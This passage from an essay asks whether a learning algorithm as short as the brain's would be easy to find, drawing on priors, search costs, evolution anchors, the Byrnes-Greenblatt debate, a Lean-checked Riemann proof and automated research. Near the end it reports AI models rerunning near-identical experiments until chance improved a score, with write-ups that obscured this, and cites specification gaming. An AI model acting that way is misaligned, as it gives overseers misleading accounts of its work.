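With ten classes of object, EMPA has to choose among more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, which takes about 125 bits, nearly as many as the code-breaker's key. Yet it typically finds the right game within several hundred moves, because each collision reveals one of the rules and it can solve the problem in pieces. The code-breaker can't do this, since a partly correct key reveals nothing. A prior that divides a problem up in this way can save an enormous amount of searching.

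The comparison favors EMPA in two ways. It receives a list of objects and positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see. More importantly, its assumptions come from the same description language the games are written in, and Tsividis and colleagues say it remains open whether the approach would work where the assumptions fit less closely. The concepts also weren't enough by themselves. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random moves, it failed at many of the games.

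Machines can also acquire this kind of knowledge from data. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning, on twelve games of the same type. Nobody had programmed the models with EMPA's concepts or trained them on these games, though their instructions included a general description of grid games and some hints about discovering rules. Seven of the eight matched the human pattern of moves before a first win more closely than EMPA did. EfficientZero V2 needed far more experience, which suggests that model-based learning is inefficient without the right starting knowledge. The best reasoning model solved 65% of the levels, EMPA solved 64% and people solved 75%.

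On these games, EMPA's prior helped about as much as the reasoning models' prior. A small team wrote EMPA's prior by hand, while the reasoning models' prior is spread over billions of parameters and took trillions of tokens to learn.

### Evolving a starting point

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated how evolution might have found priors without a designer. In each generation, they trained a group of networks briefly and selected those that did best. The next generation inherited slightly altered copies of the winners' starting weights, but nothing the winners had learned.

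One task was to learn which attributes belong to which things, such as that a canary can sing and fly. A network with random starting weights needed 1,597 passes through the training material to reach the target. After 4,000 generations of evolution, a network needed 148. Before training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than the random ones, so they had inherited an ability to learn it faster rather than the answers themselves.

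That tenfold saving is in training time. Every pass used the same examples, so the result doesn't show that an evolved network can learn from fewer of them. The search itself, with 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes for each network, would have taken about 40 million passes. About 28,000 later learners would have to benefit before the passes they saved matched that total, but a species can easily have that many descendants.

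The journal eLife, which published the study with its reviews, called it "useful" but its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that go through brief training and random changes but no selection, to show how much selection contributes. The same reviewer thought evolution should prepare a network for a range of tasks, not just the one the researchers then test it on. Another pointed out that the method closely resembles earlier work on learning to learn, some of it decades old.

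The most serious criticism for the genome-size argument is that these networks inherit every weight, which a human brain can't do. The study therefore shows that a good starting point can speed up learning, but it doesn't show that one with a short description can do so.

How much data a prior saves depends on the learner's computing power, the data it already has and the world it is trying to predict, so the prior's length in bits isn't enough to determine it. Patel is right that the genome can't contain a trained model, but it could contain a few assumptions that let a child learn from less data than training such a model takes. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to build candidate assumptions into a machine and measure how much less data it needs. They have done this for weight sharing and for simple games, but for most of what a child inherits, nobody yet knows which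 assumptions to build in.

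## Whether a short learning algorithm is easy to find

The forecast of sudden progress depends on premise 4, that people or AI systems can find a program as small as the brain's learning algorithm. Even a program of a few megabytes can be impossible to find by trial and error, because the number of candidates doubles with every added bit.

### Blind search

Suppose an engineer has a perfect test for learning algorithms and tries programs at random until one passes. Yudkowsky guesses that the brain's share of the genome is 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits, so there are 2^60,000,000 candidate programs of that length. Random search is hardly more practical for much shorter programs. The figures for the two scripts below assume 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character.

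| Program | Length in bits | Number of programs that long |
|---|---|---|
| Table for a five-state Turing machine | 44 | 14 digits |
| *microgpt*, 200 lines | 64,000 | About 19,000 digits |
| *nanoGPT*, 600 lines | 192,000 | About 58,000 digits |
| Yudkowsky's guess for the brain | 60 million | About 18 million digits |

Real code is repetitive and would compress, but even if *microgpt* shrank tenfold, the number of possible programs of that length would have more than 1,900 digits. Karpathy can't have written it by searching blindly through them.

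In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described an orderly version of blind search for problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs every program at once, giving a program of ℓ bits about 2^−ℓ of the computer's time, and checks whatever each one produces. If a program p produces a correct answer in T(p) steps, including the check, the search succeeds within roughly

2^|p| × T(p) steps

Running time matters a lot for learning algorithms, because a candidate has to train for a while before anyone can tell whether it is any good. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* uses a figure of 2 × 10^25 operations for training GPT-4. If testing a program took only one operation, that much computing could test every program up to 84 bits long, or about ten characters of text.

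A search can stop at any program that works, so the number of tries it needs depends on how rare good learning algorithms are among the candidates, and program length isn't quite the right exponent. If one candidate in a thousand works, a random search needs about a thousand tries, however long the programs are. Nobody can infer how rare good learning algorithms are from the size of the genome.

### Partial successes and borrowed parts

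Real searches take fewer tries mainly because they can build on partly correct answers. Suppose the 60 million bits divide into 6 million pieces of 10 bits each, and a test can tell when any one piece is correct. Each piece has 1,024 versions, so the whole search takes at most about 6 billion tries, and computers routinely do larger searches.

An AI agent described in *An apple picking model for AI R&D* benefited from this kind of structure when it tried to shorten the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2. Over about two days, it tested some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time by about 11%. There are more than 10^38 ways to choose 20 changes out of 700, but the agent didn't have to compare them, because the useful changes still helped when it combined them. In a public competition with a similar goal, contributors reduced the training time from 45 minutes to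 1.4 minutes over 77 records.

Understanding shortens what is left to find. A student who knows the chain rule from calculus can derive backpropagation in about a page. For that student, the relevant length is K(A | what the student already knows) rather than K(A), and it may be very small. Naming one function from a library of 1,000 well-chosen functions takes about 10 bits, so a design that combines five of them takes about 50 bits. A large computer could try every such design if each test were quick. However, somebody has to build the library first, and that work is easy to forget once the library exists.

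None of these savings is guaranteed. If a programmer writes backpropagation correctly except for one reversed sign, training makes the network steadily worse. A search that keeps only improvements would discard that program, although it is one character from working. At 7.5 megabytes, the brain's learning algorithm could be a collection of tricks that each help a little, and a patient team could then find them one at a time. It could also have a few central parts that are useless without one another.

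### What evolution spent

Evolution did find the algorithm, so its spending gives one estimate of the search cost. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked this out in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which tried to predict how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Her evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first nervous systems. In round numbers, there were about 10^21 animals alive at a time, most of them as simple as tiny worms. Each brain did about 10^4 operations per second, and evolution had on the order of 10^16 seconds:

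10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

These 10^41 operations are 5 × 10^15 times what GPT-4's training took, but they are still very few for a blind search. At one operation per test, they would cover every program of up to 136 bits, or 17 bytes, whereas selection protects 60 to 85 megabytes of the human genome. Evolution must therefore have relied heavily on partial successes.

Cotra's genome anchor keeps the genome and replaces the search method. She imagined a system with about as many adjustable numbers as the whole genome has bytes, roughly 7.5 × 10^8, and supposed that engineers would train it with methods like those they use on neural networks. A genome proves its worth over a lifetime, so one data point is about 10^9 seconds (some 30 years) of computation by something the size of a human brain, at perhaps 10^15 operations per second. If training needs about one data point for each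 adjustable number, the bill is

7.5 × 10^8 × 10^9 × 10^15 ≈ 10^33 operations

Cotra's formula for the amount of data was more elaborate than this but gave a broadly similar figure. The genome is equally long in both calculations, yet the evolution anchor is about a hundred million times larger. Counting only functional DNA would divide the genome anchor by about ten and leave the evolution anchor unchanged. She gave each anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast and put more weight on estimates based on ordinary neural networks.

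The computation required could exceed 10^41, because that sum covers brains but not the bodies and surroundings that tested them, which a computer rerun of evolution would also have to simulate in some form. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. The requirement could also be lower, because evolution was selecting for legs and immune systems as well as brains, and most of the worms in Cotra's sum had little to do with the ancestry of intelligent animals.

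Carl Shulman and Bostrom argued in their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, everyone who wonders how likely it is lives on a planet where it did arise. They would look back on a successful search of a few hundred million years in both cases, so the success doesn't show that a second search of the same size would work.

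How much this worry matters depends on whether one's own existence counts as evidence, which philosophers have not settled. Under the self-indication assumption, theories that predict more observers are more probable for that reason. This favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily, which roughly cancels the worry. The worry remains under the main rival view.

Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on settling this. Octopuses and vertebrates independently became good at solving problems, starting from a common ancestor with at most a very simple nervous system. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so they weren't bound to find clever octopuses. That they did suggests that evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system doesn't take astonishing luck. There is no comparable evidence about the step from clever animals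 to ones that do science, which evolution has taken only once. The small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees suggests that this step was short, but it could still have been improbable.

### Compactness as a warning

The computer scientist Eric Baum accepts most of the genome-size argument but concludes that a short learning algorithm would be hard to find. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), he describes the mind as the product of a compact program in DNA. He thinks compactness explains why minds cope with new situations, because a short program that fits a vast range of experience must have captured something real about the world. But he argues that finding such a program takes an enormous amount of computation, which evolution could do and people would probably struggle to repeat.

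A standard result in computer science illustrates his point. Given a list of example inputs and the right answer for each, anyone can quickly write a program that stores the list and looks the answers up. But finding the smallest finite-state machine (a simple kind of computer) that gives the same answers is NP-hard, which means every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On a much smaller scale, Shuvaev and colleagues had to train their digit recogniser for longer when it also had to fit through a genomic bottleneck.

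Results on how long it can take to find a short program concern the worst case, and real problems are often easier. Engineers also don't need the shortest program. A learning algorithm ten times as long as the brain's would be just as useful, and there are many more programs of that length to find. Baum's argument is strongest if only compact programs generalise well. Language models are evidence against that, since they generalise with billions of parameters, although they need far more data than people do.

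### Engineers in place of evolution

Byrnes thinks the amount of search evolution needed is the wrong guide to how hard the algorithm would be for people to find. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a 2021 post, he compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train an AI system, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. Engineers would then do the job evolution did, but they could work as the inventors of aircraft did, by studying birds and aerodynamics and testing their ideas rather than breeding generations of flying machines.

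He also says automated search makes sense for programs that run quickly, so that a computer can test millions of them, and that are too complicated for people to write. A program that labels photographs fits this description, because it has to recognize trucks from every side. He argues that learning algorithms are the opposite, because testing one may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind it are simple.

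The part about testing seems right to me, but the part about simplicity assumes what the genome-size argument is supposed to establish. Sixty megabytes has room for 1.5 million lines of code, and if the brain's learning algorithm took up even a tenth of that, most programmers would call it complicated. Under Byrnes's rule, such an algorithm would be a poor fit for both human design and automated search.

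Byrnes supported his view by pointing out that, as of 2021, people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and computers had at most adjusted a few settings. He allowed a partial exception for GPT-3, which had developed the ability to pick up patterns from the text it was given during training, without anyone programming it. He doubted that this was the right kind of learning, because GPT-3 didn't build lasting knowledge from those patterns.

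One objection is that if the algorithm were so suitable for human design, someone would already have designed it. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 didn't exist in 2015 either, because nobody had yet invented the transformer. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the algorithm can't exist, but it doesn't indicate how long finding it will take. Design is still a search, and the effort it takes includes the work spent on every failed theory of the cortex. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, there are dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, and they all disagree.

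He is more persuasive about why evolution was slow. An early human had nobody to share ideas with or learn them from, so a good learning algorithm may have brought few benefits until a culture existed. Programmers don't have to wait for a culture to develop, because they can give a machine a library from the start.

### Thirty person-years or many thousands

Byrnes suggests that brain-like AI will "probably" take 5 to 25 years to develop, and his guess of 0 to 30 person-years of research covers only the stretch after its first impressive results. Even for that stretch, the guess is extremely low. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* expects language models to need millions of person-years of research to cover a similar stretch.

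His main reason is that he believes intelligence has a simple core, which would let a single design learn new subjects without further engineering. He also argues that a language model becomes useful early by imitating human text, and then developers struggle to improve it. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. It would look unimpressive until its learning algorithm was nearly right, and by then little would be left to fix. He adds that neuroscientists have published roughly 100,000 detailed papers on the brain, which engineers could search for the remaining tricks once they understood the outline.

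Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that language models also have a core short enough for a 30-page guide, yet took years to develop. He also thought the brain looked far more complex than a language model.

Greenblatt expects a weaker version of any new approach to appear first, perhaps one that needs a thousand times more computation than a brain to reach the same level. Companies would run it on their largest computers and combine it with language models, so it would become useful well before it was efficient. He predicts that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

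He disputes the AlphaZero comparison too. Go programs took many years to improve from decent amateur level to champion level. Even for AlphaZero, he estimates that going from skilled human to clearly superhuman play would have taken 30 to 300 times more computing if the developers had chosen the best setup at each level.

Byrnes had anticipated some of this. He argued that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck held the system back for a long time while still letting it be impressive, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt answers that the bottleneck is the algorithm's efficiency, which he expects to improve only slowly. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that the long series of improvements to language models is partly a myth, and that the real part comes from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

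I think Greenblatt's example shows decisively that the length of an explanation written afterwards doesn't measure the work that came before it, or the work still needed to make the method perform well. The example is weaker evidence about the final stage of development, because much of the effort behind language models went into data and larger computers. The size of the genome can't settle the dispute about that stage, since a 7.5-megabyte algorithm could go from useless to highly capable in one step or in many.

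### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes compared the core of intelligence to a proof that looks elegant in hindsight, and used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of an unsolved problem. Proposed in 1859, it is the conjecture that a certain function equals zero only in particular places, and the locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Nobody had proved the hypothesis by 2025, despite a million-dollar prize, but Byrnes argued that this doesn't show that the proof must be intricate.

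The example has since become testable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof correct.

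*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the method into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well:

1. The hard part puts a limit on certain weighted sums over the prime numbers, and shows that the sums stay below it throughout a series of very long intervals. This draws on several advanced parts of number theory. For sums up to x, it applies one construction, the theta lift, about √x times in a row.
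2. A zero on the wrong side of the critical line would push the sums over the limit somewhere in those intervals, so there is no such zero.
3. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros on the other side as well.

The original proof summarized above filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Volunteers tried to trim it, but *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that automatic removal of unused code saved only about 8%, and that the final argument made up 6.6% of the total. The rest built the tools that argument needed, many of which had never been in Mathlib. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

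At 40 characters a line, the original proof is about 700 megabytes and the rewrite about 3. These lengths are conditional on Mathlib, which both versions use. The proof shrank more than 200-fold in five days, but only after someone had found the long version. Engineers might likewise find a long learning algorithm first and later discover a compact one within it, which would get around Baum's difficulty.

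The proof also shows that description length has little to do with how much computation a search takes. A short program could write out every possible Lean file, shortest first, and stop at the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. It would need little more than a proof checker, which can be a few thousand lines long. That program is a complete description of a proof and is far shorter than the 76,000 lines. Anyone could have written it years ago, but it would never have finished running.

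The proof does not yet look elegant in hindsight. Rubinstein's guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. A simple proof may still turn up, but so far the case doesn't support the idea that a small core went unnoticed, because most of the original proof consisted of technical machinery.

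The Riemann Hypothesis example does support Byrnes on timing. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Alpöge's timeline as 6 October to 16 November, and shortly before the announcement forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. A problem that had been open for 167 years was solved in about six weeks. Those six weeks built on earlier work, however. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions months of expert-guided work with Claude, and a number theorist's remark that the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) likewise concludes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

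Someone searching for a mathematical proof can also check each small step by computer before moving on, and a step that passes stays correct. Jay reports that a powerful machine compiled the original proof in 21 hours, which is less than half a second per file. Nobody in AI research has a checker that can confirm that ten lines of a learning algorithm belong in a machine that learns like a child.

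### Machines that search for learning rules

Researchers have tried to find learning algorithms by automated search, and the results have improved since Byrnes wrote in 2021. An early attempt was AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020. Each candidate was a small program with three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the right answer. All three parts began empty. The search repeatedly copied one of the better programs and changed the copy at random, using about 65 basic mathematical operations.

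The task was to distinguish two kinds of object in greatly reduced photographs. The search found simple linear methods and then small neural networks trained by backpropagation, which nobody had supplied. It later added refinements, such as noise in the inputs. The best program scored about 84%, compared with about 82% for a similar hand-designed network.

In one automated search for learning algorithms, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, so finding one by luck would be like guessing 40 random bits correctly. The search was feasible because its tasks were so small that each processor core could test thousands of programs a second. Even then, it mostly rediscovered methods known for decades. If an algorithm's advantages appeared only after a week of training, each core could test only about a billionth as many programs in the same time.

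With DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind went beyond known methods. They searched for a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The rule was a neural network rather than a set of written instructions. It took in a learning agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and determined how the agent should adjust its behaviour and predictions. Many agents learned at once in different games, and the researchers used backpropagation to adjust the rule to improve the agents' scores.

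The researchers developed one version on 57 Atari games, where it beat every learning rule people had designed. It also did well on new games, including a set of 16 on which it outperformed the best existing methods. The search took 1,024 specialised processors about 64 hours and, by their count, needed only about as much play as three ordinary experiments on the 57 games. That is remarkably little computation, so Byrnes's claim that learning algorithms are a terrible fit for automated search looks too strong.

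However, people supplied backpropagation, the agents' networks and the general form of the rule, so DiscoRL's search only had to fill in the rest. The search could also calculate which small adjustments would improve the rule, which gave it useful feedback at every step. Nobody has shown that the same method could find the basic design of a new kind of learner, where there may be no working version to adjust.

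AI agents that write code have often stayed close to what already works, though they can in principle change anything. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that, in a contest to train an image recogniser as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule. The later model Fable introduced new ideas of its own.

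In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI set a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI gave two models a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published, human-developed technique that the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, enough for about four training runs of *nanoGPT*'s size.

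On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its technique slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups obscured this. Partial credit is much less useful to a searcher that mistakes luck for partial success, or pretends to.

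The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis isn't quite fair, because these models had a limited budget and no expert guiding them, and the comparison covers only one technique. But the difference in how easily errors can be detected probably matters, since Lean rejects a false step immediately, while a useless change to a training method can look like an improvement for several runs.

Owen and Bye also report that three models failed to match the original result even when they knew the published method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had apparently memorised the paper, and the researchers gave Fable 5 the full text. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several failed experiments. Byrnes expects the details in the neuroscience literature to be easy to add once someone understands the brain in outline. These models had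 both the outline and the details in a single paper on a far simpler subject, and still couldn't make the method work as well as its inventors had.
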